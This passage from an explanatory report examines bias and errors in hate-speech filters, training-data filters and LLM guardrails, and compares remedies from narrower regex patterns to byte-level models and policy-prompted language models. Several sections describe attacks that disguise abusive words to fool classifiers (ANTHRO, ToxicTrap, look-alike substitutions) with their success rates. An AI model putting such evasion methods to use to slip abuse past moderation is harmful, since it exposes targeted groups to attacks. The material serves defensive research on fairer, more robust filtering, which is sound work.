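Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of a group's name by comparing scores for pairs of sentences that differed only in that name, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". They tested about 26,000 pairs of template sentences and 9,000 pairs based on HateXplain. Every service scored LGBTQIA+ terms higher than the corresponding majority terms. The average gap for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most services scored terms for Latin American people slightly lower than terms for white people. Lower scores can leave a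 group less protected, because a filter is less likely to flag attacks that name it.

The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a mistake by masking words and measuring how the score changed. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false flags on ToxiGen, 26 were identity terms. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts get through.

Finally, two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the errors and sorted them by cause. The ranges below cover the five services.

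| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| **Harmless texts flagged** | |
| Descriptions of hateful or sensitive subjects | 9–35% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6–27% |
| Slur used without hate | 5–23% |
| Swear word used without hate | 2–6% |
| Counterspeech | 6–9% |
| Reclaimed language | 0–10% |
| **Hateful texts missed** | |
| Implicit hate | 19–28% |
| Unfamiliar name for the group | 8–15% |
| Altered spelling | 0–3% |

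Altered spelling caused very few of the missed attacks, so patterns for disguised words would have helped these services little on this data. Such patterns might help more on a site where people try to evade filters. The errors came only from ToxiGen and HateXplain, and ToxiGen's statements contain hardly any slurs to disguise. Some of the unfamiliar names for groups may also have been altered slurs.

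The researchers judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false flags to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless, so the services were right in those cases. The services have also changed. OpenAI released a newer moderation model soon after the tests ended, and Perspective is about to close.

### Filters that clean training data

Language model developers use similar filters to choose web pages for training. The best-known case is C4, the dataset used to train Google's T5. Its word-list filter removed pages in African American English almost seven times as often as pages in White-aligned English.

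According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, that list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A wrong match there removes one suggestion, but in C4 it deleted a whole page. The researchers recommend against using blocklists to filter web pages for training data.

Many developers now use trained classifiers alongside or instead of word lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to disclose less about their filters. They then compared seven filters on the same web pages. The two word lists removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin. The table shows the results for the other five, which are three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. The quality filters keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have recommended.

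| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resembles recommended pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing a word list with a classifier didn't reliably narrow the gap between men and women. The sexual-word list removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as those of Western men. For the classifier profanity-check, the ratio was 4.2. Perspective's removal rates were almost equal across the groups, but with a cut-off of 0.8 it removed very little.

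The subject of the pages probably explains part of the gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed. A developer may want to remove those pages, but doing so also changes which women appear in a model's training data.

The quality filters removed mentions of men more often, but they are a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia filter kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged, and the other quality filter kept about 70%. The toxicity classifiers also often disagreed with each other: profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

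The later audit by Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, models that check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. The table shows how often each guardrail flagged sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged.

| Guardrail | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
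| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guardrails are trained models, but their decisions matched the sexual-word list more closely than they matched the slur list or the two toxicity classifiers. For MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreement with the sexual-word list was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The guardrails may have learned to react to the same words, or the guardrails and the list may both have flagged content that was actually sexual. In this sample, the sentences about transgender people contained listed sexual words more often, which could explain some of the gap.

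Two student readers reviewed a sample weighted toward disputed sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which automated systems had flagged, described an African-American drag queen as one of a story's most compelling characters.

The evidence that the filters also let hate through is weaker. Of the sentences that passed all four training-data filters, MD-Judge assigned 2,948 to a category covering toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. Many of these may be harmless, given how often the students disagreed with the guardrails.

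### How one group can suffer both errors

A filter that relies on slurs and group names can flag a targeted group's harmless messages because they contain those words, and miss attacks on the group that don't. On Twitch, the filter for sexuality and gender caught fewer than one in five hateful texts, while AutoMod flagged a sentence that wished LGBTQ people freedom. Hartmann and colleagues found both problems in commercial services.

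Only some of this evidence concerns word matching. The C4 list and the two lists that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested match words by design, and Twitch's hidden stage seems to, judging by its behavior. The commercial services, the toxicity classifiers and the guardrails are trained models, and Twitch says AutoMod is one too. These models can also make both kinds of error, so an operator who removed every pattern would not eliminate the errors.

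The tests also suggest that a new pattern would matter most in a filter that rarely flags harmless texts about a group. Suppose a slur pattern matches 1% of the harmless texts about a group that a filter had let through. If the filter had wrongly flagged 92.5% of harmless texts about the group, as Google's service did at best for ToxiGen's statements about Jewish people, the rate would barely rise, to 92.6%. If it had wrongly flagged only 1.2%, Perspective's overall rate on ToxiGen, the rate would nearly double, to 2.2%.

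## Alternatives to pattern matching and what they fix

Developers can narrow their patterns, train a classifier to handle disguised words, or use a language model to classify the text. To serve the people whom slurs insult, a remedy needs both high recall on disguised abuse and a low false positive rate for each group, but researchers have often tested only one of these.

| Remedy | Tests on disguised abuse | Tests of false positives by group |
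|---|---|---|
| Narrower patterns | None | None |
| Models that read characters | Yes, with artificial disguises | Partly, on plainly spelled text |
| Training on disguised text | Yes | None |
| Training on corrected false positives | None | Yes, by dialect |
| Training for robustness to synonyms | None | Yes, by group mentioned |
| Language models with a written policy | Yes, mostly on short test sentences | Yes, on short test sentences |

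### Narrower patterns

The easiest remedy is to narrow the pattern. The finished pattern for "damn" allows any number of symbols or spaces between letters, so it flags exam answers that read "D, A, M, N". If the developer replaces each `\W*` with `[.*_-]?`, the pattern allows at most one full stop, asterisk, underscore or hyphen in each gap. It still catches `d.a.m.n` and `d-a-m-n` and no longer flags the exam answers, but it misses `d a m n`. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which disguises a site's users write.

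Developers can also list exceptions, such as "Niger" and "Pakistan". The program has to check for these before it shortens repeated letters. Exceptions reduce recall somewhat, because an attacker can use an exempt spelling as a disguise. Exempting only the capitalised form would make this slightly harder, but the program would then flag people who type their country's name in lower case.

Exempting a country's name from a slur pattern can greatly reduce bias. In the earlier invented example, the pattern added 288 false flags on texts about the targeted group and raised the ratio of false positive rates from 2.0 to 3.3. If 200 of those flags came from the country's name, exempting it would lower the ratio to 2.3.

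Keeping slurs and profanity on separate lists lets the operator treat them differently. A gaming site could ignore "damn" and hold slurs for review, whereas with a single list it would have to tolerate or restrict both. Separating the lists doesn't change what either one matches.

A match can also prompt review instead of removal. In the same example (without the exemption), the slur pattern flags 60 more attacks and 366 harmless texts, so moderators must read 426 messages to find the 60. If they wrongly remove a tenth of the harmless texts, that is about 37 instead of 366, and the ratio is 2.1. But if they wrongly remove 30% of the harmless texts about the group and 10% of the others, the ratio is 2.4. Such a difference is realistic, because the workers who labelled tweets for Sap and colleagues judged African American English more harshly when they knew nothing about the author.

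*Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes human review as costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. The operator must also decide whether to hold a message until it is reviewed, which delays harmless posts, or publish it in the meantime, which exposes the target to any real attack.

### Models that read characters

Disguises cause errors in many classifiers because changing a letter changes the tokens the model receives. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that avoids this by having no fixed vocabulary. It reads bytes and learns during training how to group them.

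For "id1ot", which is five bytes long, the grouping works like this:

1. The model divides the word into blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. The byte "1" belongs to the blocks "1", "1o", "id1" and "id1o".
2. It combines the bytes in each block into a single list of numbers.
3. A small scoring network rates how useful each block is at that position, and the model converts the four ratings into weights that add up to 1.
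4. The model adds up the four blocks' numbers in proportion to their weights. If "id1" has a weight of 0.7, it contributes most of the result.
5. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the text and makes the rest of the processing faster.

Training adjusts the scoring network together with the rest of the model, so the model can learn groupings that help it recognise abuse. A single substitution also changes less of the input than it would if a tokeniser cut the word into unfamiliar fragments.

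To test the design, Lees and colleagues disguised the comments in a public English dataset. They replaced letters with look-alikes at rates from 0% to 50%, in steps of 10%. An "a" could become "4" or "@", and vowels could also be replaced with asterisks or dropped. At 50%, two or three letters of "idiot" would change on average. They disguised harmless and toxic comments alike, so a model couldn't do well just by treating odd spelling as toxic.

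None of the models had trained on these disguises. They all performed about equally well on ordinary text and worse as the disguises increased, but the byte-based model did best at every level above 0%. After further training on text with 30% of its letters disguised, the byte-based model returned to its original AUC of about 0.86. A subword-based comparison model reached 0.845, 0.021 below its own score on ordinary text.

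These results measure ranking, so they don't give the recall at any particular cut-off. Lees and colleagues also say their disguises don't represent what attackers write. The collection of human-written disguises showed that people prefer repeated letters, hyphens and sound-alike spellings.

The byte-based design helped much less with covert toxicity, such as microaggressions. On a test of such comments, the byte-based model and a subword model of similar size both had an AUC of about 0.60; random guessing would score 0.5.

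The paper also tests for bias against identity terms, using about two million template sentences in 12 languages. Most results were above 0.7 on Borkan and colleagues' three AUC measures. But for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, which means toxic sentences without the word scored higher than harmless sentences with it no more than half the time. The byte-based model had the better score on more combinations of group and language than a subword model did, but both needed further work.

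On real English comments, the byte-based model was right 82.6% of the time for the identity group on which it did worst. A subword model with the same training scored 81.8%, so reading bytes made little difference. These accuracies count both false flags and missed abuse as errors. Lees and colleagues ran both bias tests on plainly spelled text, so the results don't show whether the model wrongly flags more harmless messages about some groups when those messages contain disguised words.

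Perspective began using the design in December 2021 for ten new languages. English and the other languages it already supported stayed on older models at that point, so tests of English comments from around then may not reflect the new design. The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February and does not directly help users move to another tool before the service closes.

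### Training on disguised text

A developer can also keep an ordinary classifier and train it on disguised examples, which is called adversarial training. Le and colleagues tried this against ANTHRO, their tool for attacking classifiers with human-written disguises. They collected a second set of disguises from 34 million news comments and used it to add one disguised text to the training data for every original.

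They also built a classifier that replaces each word with a code for its sound before labeling the text. The table shows how often ANTHRO fooled each classifier.

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Hate speech tweets | Cyberbullying texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72% | 82% | 71% |
| BERT trained on disguised text | 41% | 30% | 35% |
| Sound-based classifier | 14% | 2% | 15% |

The sound-based classifier did best until the attacker could also use artificial typing errors, many of which change a word's sound. The combined attack fooled it 86% of the time on Wikipedia comments and 92% on cyberbullying texts. The same attack fooled the retrained BERT 72% and 67% of the time, so anyone who could keep testing new spellings could still fool both models easily.

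Retraining worked better against people who disguise words at random, without first testing the disguises on the classifier. As Le and colleagues disguised more of each comment this way, the retrained BERT's recall stayed fairly steady, while Perspective's fell.

Every text in these tests was toxic, so the tests could not measure false positives. The sound-based classifier risks producing them because its codes ignore doubled letters. "Niger" and the N-word have the same code, so the classifier can distinguish them only by the surrounding words. Developers of patterns try to remove this same false match by adding exceptions.

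*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) tests a broader attack called ToxicTrap. It finds the words that most affect a classifier's decision, then misspells them or replaces them with similar words until the classifier no longer labels the text toxic. In one example, replacing "idiot" with another insult cut a toxicity estimate from 93% to less than 1%.

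The researchers used the Davidson tweets to retrain a classifier on examples from ToxicTrap and, separately, on examples from five other attacks. The table gives recall on ordinary tweets, averaged across the dataset's three labels.

| Training | Share of ToxicTrap attacks that succeeded | Recall on ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets only | 72% | 71% |
| With ToxicTrap examples | 11% | 72% |
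| With examples from five other attacks | 6% | 64% |

Training the classifier on a single attack improved its resistance with no visible drawback. Training it on five protected it better, even against an attack it had not seen, but made it less accurate on ordinary tweets.

Bespalov and colleagues don't report false positives by group, and training on some of their examples could cause more. In a tweet complaining about a band, ToxicTrap replaced a swear word with "lousy". The new tweet isn't offensive by most standards, but the method counts it as a successful disguise of an offensive one. A classifier trained on many such examples could learn to flag harmless complaints.

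ToxicTrap also alters only toxic texts. If nearly every misspelling in the training data appears in a toxic text, the classifier can learn to treat misspelling itself as a sign of abuse. This would hurt people who write in dialect or mask words out of courtesy. Developers can reduce the risk by disguising harmless texts too, as Lees and colleagues did in their additional training. The Korean test set KOTOX also includes disguised harmless texts.

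### Correcting false positives in the training data

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, start from the false flags instead. Their "obfuscation" means replacing words at random and has nothing to do with disguised spelling. The method has four steps:

1. Train a toxicity classifier and run it on labelled texts that it hasn't seen.
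2. Collect every harmless text that it wrongly flags, whoever wrote it.
3. In each one, find the word that contributes most to a second classifier's decision and replace it with a random word. Repeat until that classifier changes its decision.
4. Add the altered texts to the training data with the label "non-toxic", and train the first classifier again.

The altered texts needn't make sense, because no person will read them. They give the classifier more harmless examples that resemble its past mistakes.

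Shrestha and Srinivasan used the Davidson and Founta tweets and a third dataset, HatEval, which covers hatred of women and immigrants. They estimated each tweet's community from its dialect. The table shows the false positive rates of a simple neural network before the correction.

| Dataset | African American | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 23.9% | 21.7% | 16.6% | 9.5% |
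| Founta | 18.0% | 14.7% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| HatEval | 38.9% | 25.5% | 9.3% | 17.2% |

For each dataset, the researchers classed a community as disadvantaged if its rate was at least half the highest community's rate, and as advantaged otherwise. Asian tweets therefore count as disadvantaged in the Davidson data and advantaged in the other two datasets. The next table, calculated from the published percentage changes, gives the average rates when the same classifier also guided the word replacements.

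| Dataset | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 20.7% → 19.5% | 9.5% → 9.0% | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Founta | 16.4% → 14.7% | 2.1% → 1.7% | about 8 → about 9 |
| HatEval | 32.2% → 28.8% | 13.3% → 12.3% | 2.4 → 2.3 |

Both groups received fewer false flags in every dataset, and the gap between their false-flag rates narrowed in percentage points. The ratio between the rates hardly changed, though, and it rose in the Founta data. By this reference's definition of bias amplification, the correction therefore made the Founta classifier more biased.

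A method can also narrow the gap between groups by raising the rates for both. One of the older methods that Shrestha and Srinivasan tested for comparison cut the gap in the Davidson data by 60%, but it did so by raising the disadvantaged group's rate by 70% and more than tripling the rate for White tweets.

The improvements are also small in absolute terms. The Davidson test set has only 243 harmless tweets from the three disadvantaged communities. The classifier wrongly flagged about 53 of them before the correction and about 50 afterwards. Results for larger models were less consistent. Across all five models, 48 of 60 runs met the researchers' standard for reducing the gap without harming either group.

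The random word swaps may not be necessary. Shrestha and Srinivasan didn't compare their method with the simplest alternative, which is to add the wrongly flagged texts unaltered and label them "non-toxic". They did add unaltered texts in one comparison, but they labeled them "toxic", so the rise in false positives is unsurprising.

The classifiers' F1 scores barely changed, and some improved, so the method probably doesn't reduce recall much on ordinary abuse. The study doesn't report recall on disguised abuse.

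### Robustness to synonyms

A classifier that resists disguises may also treat groups more equally, because both require it to ignore superficial changes. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea by training classifiers to give the same answer when a word is replaced with a synonym, such as "problems" with "qualms". One method calculates the worst result that any combination of permitted replacements could produce and trains the model to improve it. The other swaps words at random during training.

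The researchers measured fairness on public comments that mention different genders and sexual orientations. For each group, they took the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the differences. They did the same for recall. A total of 0 means all groups have equal rates.

| Classifier | AUC | Total gap in false positive rates | Total gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
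| Simple neural network | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 |
| The same, trained on worst cases | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 |
| The same, trained with random swaps | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 |

The gaps narrowed in both models, and robust training narrowed them more than three methods designed to reduce bias. But a total gap of 0.005 is suspiciously small. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that a model that catches nothing in any group has no gap on their recall measure. Similarly, a model that rarely flags anything will have almost equal false positive rates across groups.

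Another result makes this explanation plausible for the simple network. After training on worst cases, the network gave the right answer for 93% of comments whichever permitted synonyms the writer used. Only about 8% of comments in large public collections of this kind are toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would score about 92%. The paper doesn't report each group's recall and false positive rate, which would settle the question. The evidence from BERT is more convincing because both gaps roughly halved and the AUC didn't fall.

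The study doesn't test disguised spelling, and a classifier that treats "problems" and "qualms" alike may still fail on "pr0blems". But it suggests that robustness and fairness needn't conflict if the classifier learns to ignore only irrelevant changes, which do not include the difference between "Niger" and the N-word.

### Language models that apply a written policy

A general-purpose language model can moderate text without special training. The operator gives it the site's rules and a message, and asks whether the message breaks them. The operator can change a rule by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new examples. An administrator on Discourse's support forum asked what to use after Perspective closes, and was advised to use a language model in this way.

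*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* compared Twitch's AutoMod with seven language models prompted with Twitch's community guidelines. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful texts, while AutoMod caught 24%. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, and AutoMod's was 0.34.

Those scores imply that the extra recall came with more false flags. If half the texts were harmless, roughly the share in the whole audit, the language models wrongly flagged between about 19% and 37% of the harmless ones, compared with about 17% for AutoMod. The comparison doesn't separate the results by group or test disguised words. It also covers only small and medium-sized open models from around 2024, which are now dated.

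Newer models make fewer errors, but Wang and Song still found false flags on reclaimed slurs in September 2026, and disguised Chinese characters still increased both kinds of error in SinoGlyphBench. Wang and Song used HateCheck, which can test the same model on both reclaimed slurs and disguised attacks, though only in short, clear sentences.

Cost and delay also matter, especially in a live chat. A regex can check a message on the operator's own computer almost instantly. Lees and colleagues reported a typical delay of about 200 milliseconds for their larger byte-based model, and 45 milliseconds for a smaller one handling 1,000 requests a second on a single specialised chip. General-purpose language models are usually much larger. The comparison with AutoMod covers only accuracy, not whether the seven models would be fast or cheap enough for Twitch.

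An operator can limit the cost by asking the language model only about messages that a cheaper detector has flagged. ToxiCR flagged 0.74% of GitHub comments, so the language model would have to read only about one comment in 134. This could remove many false flags, but it couldn't recover any abuse that the first detector missed. A loose pattern is better suited to the first stage than to the final decision, because the language model can dismiss a mention of Amsterdam or a quoted insult before the operator removes the post.

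Large platforms are already moving in this direction. Meta plans to use more advanced AI models for moderation, and Aswad, Carozza and colleagues discuss the plan in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They co-chair the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They think the change could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages that existing systems handle badly. But they warn that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and they ask Meta to publish its test results and run regular audits.

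The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) announced research into how the whole industry should use language models to moderate content. The research aims to produce guidance that protects free expression, reduces harm and follows human rights standards.

CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, responded with examples of hate that neither a slur pattern nor a character-level model would catch. In one Instagram video, a juice box emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Normalising letters would not reveal this meaning, but a language model might work it out from the rest of the post, which celebrates the Holocaust.

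### What "root causes" could mean

Zhuo and colleagues contrast patterns with "addressing root causes". That phrase could refer to skewed labels and missing context, which cause detectors to make mistakes, or to accounts that repeatedly post abuse, which are a source of the abuse itself. Fixing one of these may do nothing about the others.

**Skewed labels.** There is good evidence that better training data reduces false flags, from the harmless examples Jigsaw added for Perspective and Shrestha and Srinivasan's method. But a regex has no training data, so correcting labels doesn't change what it matches. This helps only if the match is an input to a classifier instead of blocking the text.

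Knowing who wrote a message can change how people judge it, as it did for the annotators who judged reclaimed slurs. To use this information, a platform would have to collect sensitive data about its users or guess their identity, and attackers could lie. The rest of the conversation is easier to obtain, and it could show that a writer is quoting someone or that two friends are joking. None of the tests described here measured how much conversation history reduces false flags for each group.

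**Repeated abuse.** CyberWell argues that platforms don't consistently enforce their rules against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. Acting against such an account could prevent many attacks, including those without slurs. CyberWell doesn't measure how much abuse stricter enforcement would prevent.

Penalizing accounts based on automatic flags can also make bias much worse. The invented filter in the first section wrongly flags 12% of harmless messages from a targeted group and 1.4% of those from everyone else. Suppose the site suspends anyone who receives three flags in 20 messages, and that each message has the same independent chance of a false flag. About 44% of group members who post 20 harmless messages would be suspended, compared with 0.3% of other people. The ratio between the two groups rises from 8.5 for single messages to more than 100 for suspensions.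 Counting only violations that a moderator has confirmed would avoid most of this, as long as the moderators don't share the filter's bias.

### The need to block a slur now

Even effective remedies for root causes are too slow to protect someone who is already receiving disguised slurs. Collecting labels and retraining a classifier can take weeks, and a platform has to notice repeated abuse before it can act against an account. In 2021, for example, Twitch streamers faced "hate raids", in which waves of abusive messages filled their chats. According to research cited in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, the attackers chose streamers by their demographic characteristics.

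During a raid, a developer can add a pattern for a new disguise within minutes. The operator can limit the harm to other users by switching the pattern off when the raid ends and checking what it blocked. A permanent pattern needs stronger evidence, because it will keep flagging harmless messages long after the attackers change their spelling.

Operators can also let the targeted person decide what to filter. Twitch viewers can turn on their own chat filter, and streamers can block particular words in their channels. A viewer's filter hides messages only from that viewer, so the rest of the chat can still read a friendly message that it hides by mistake, but also any slur that it catches.
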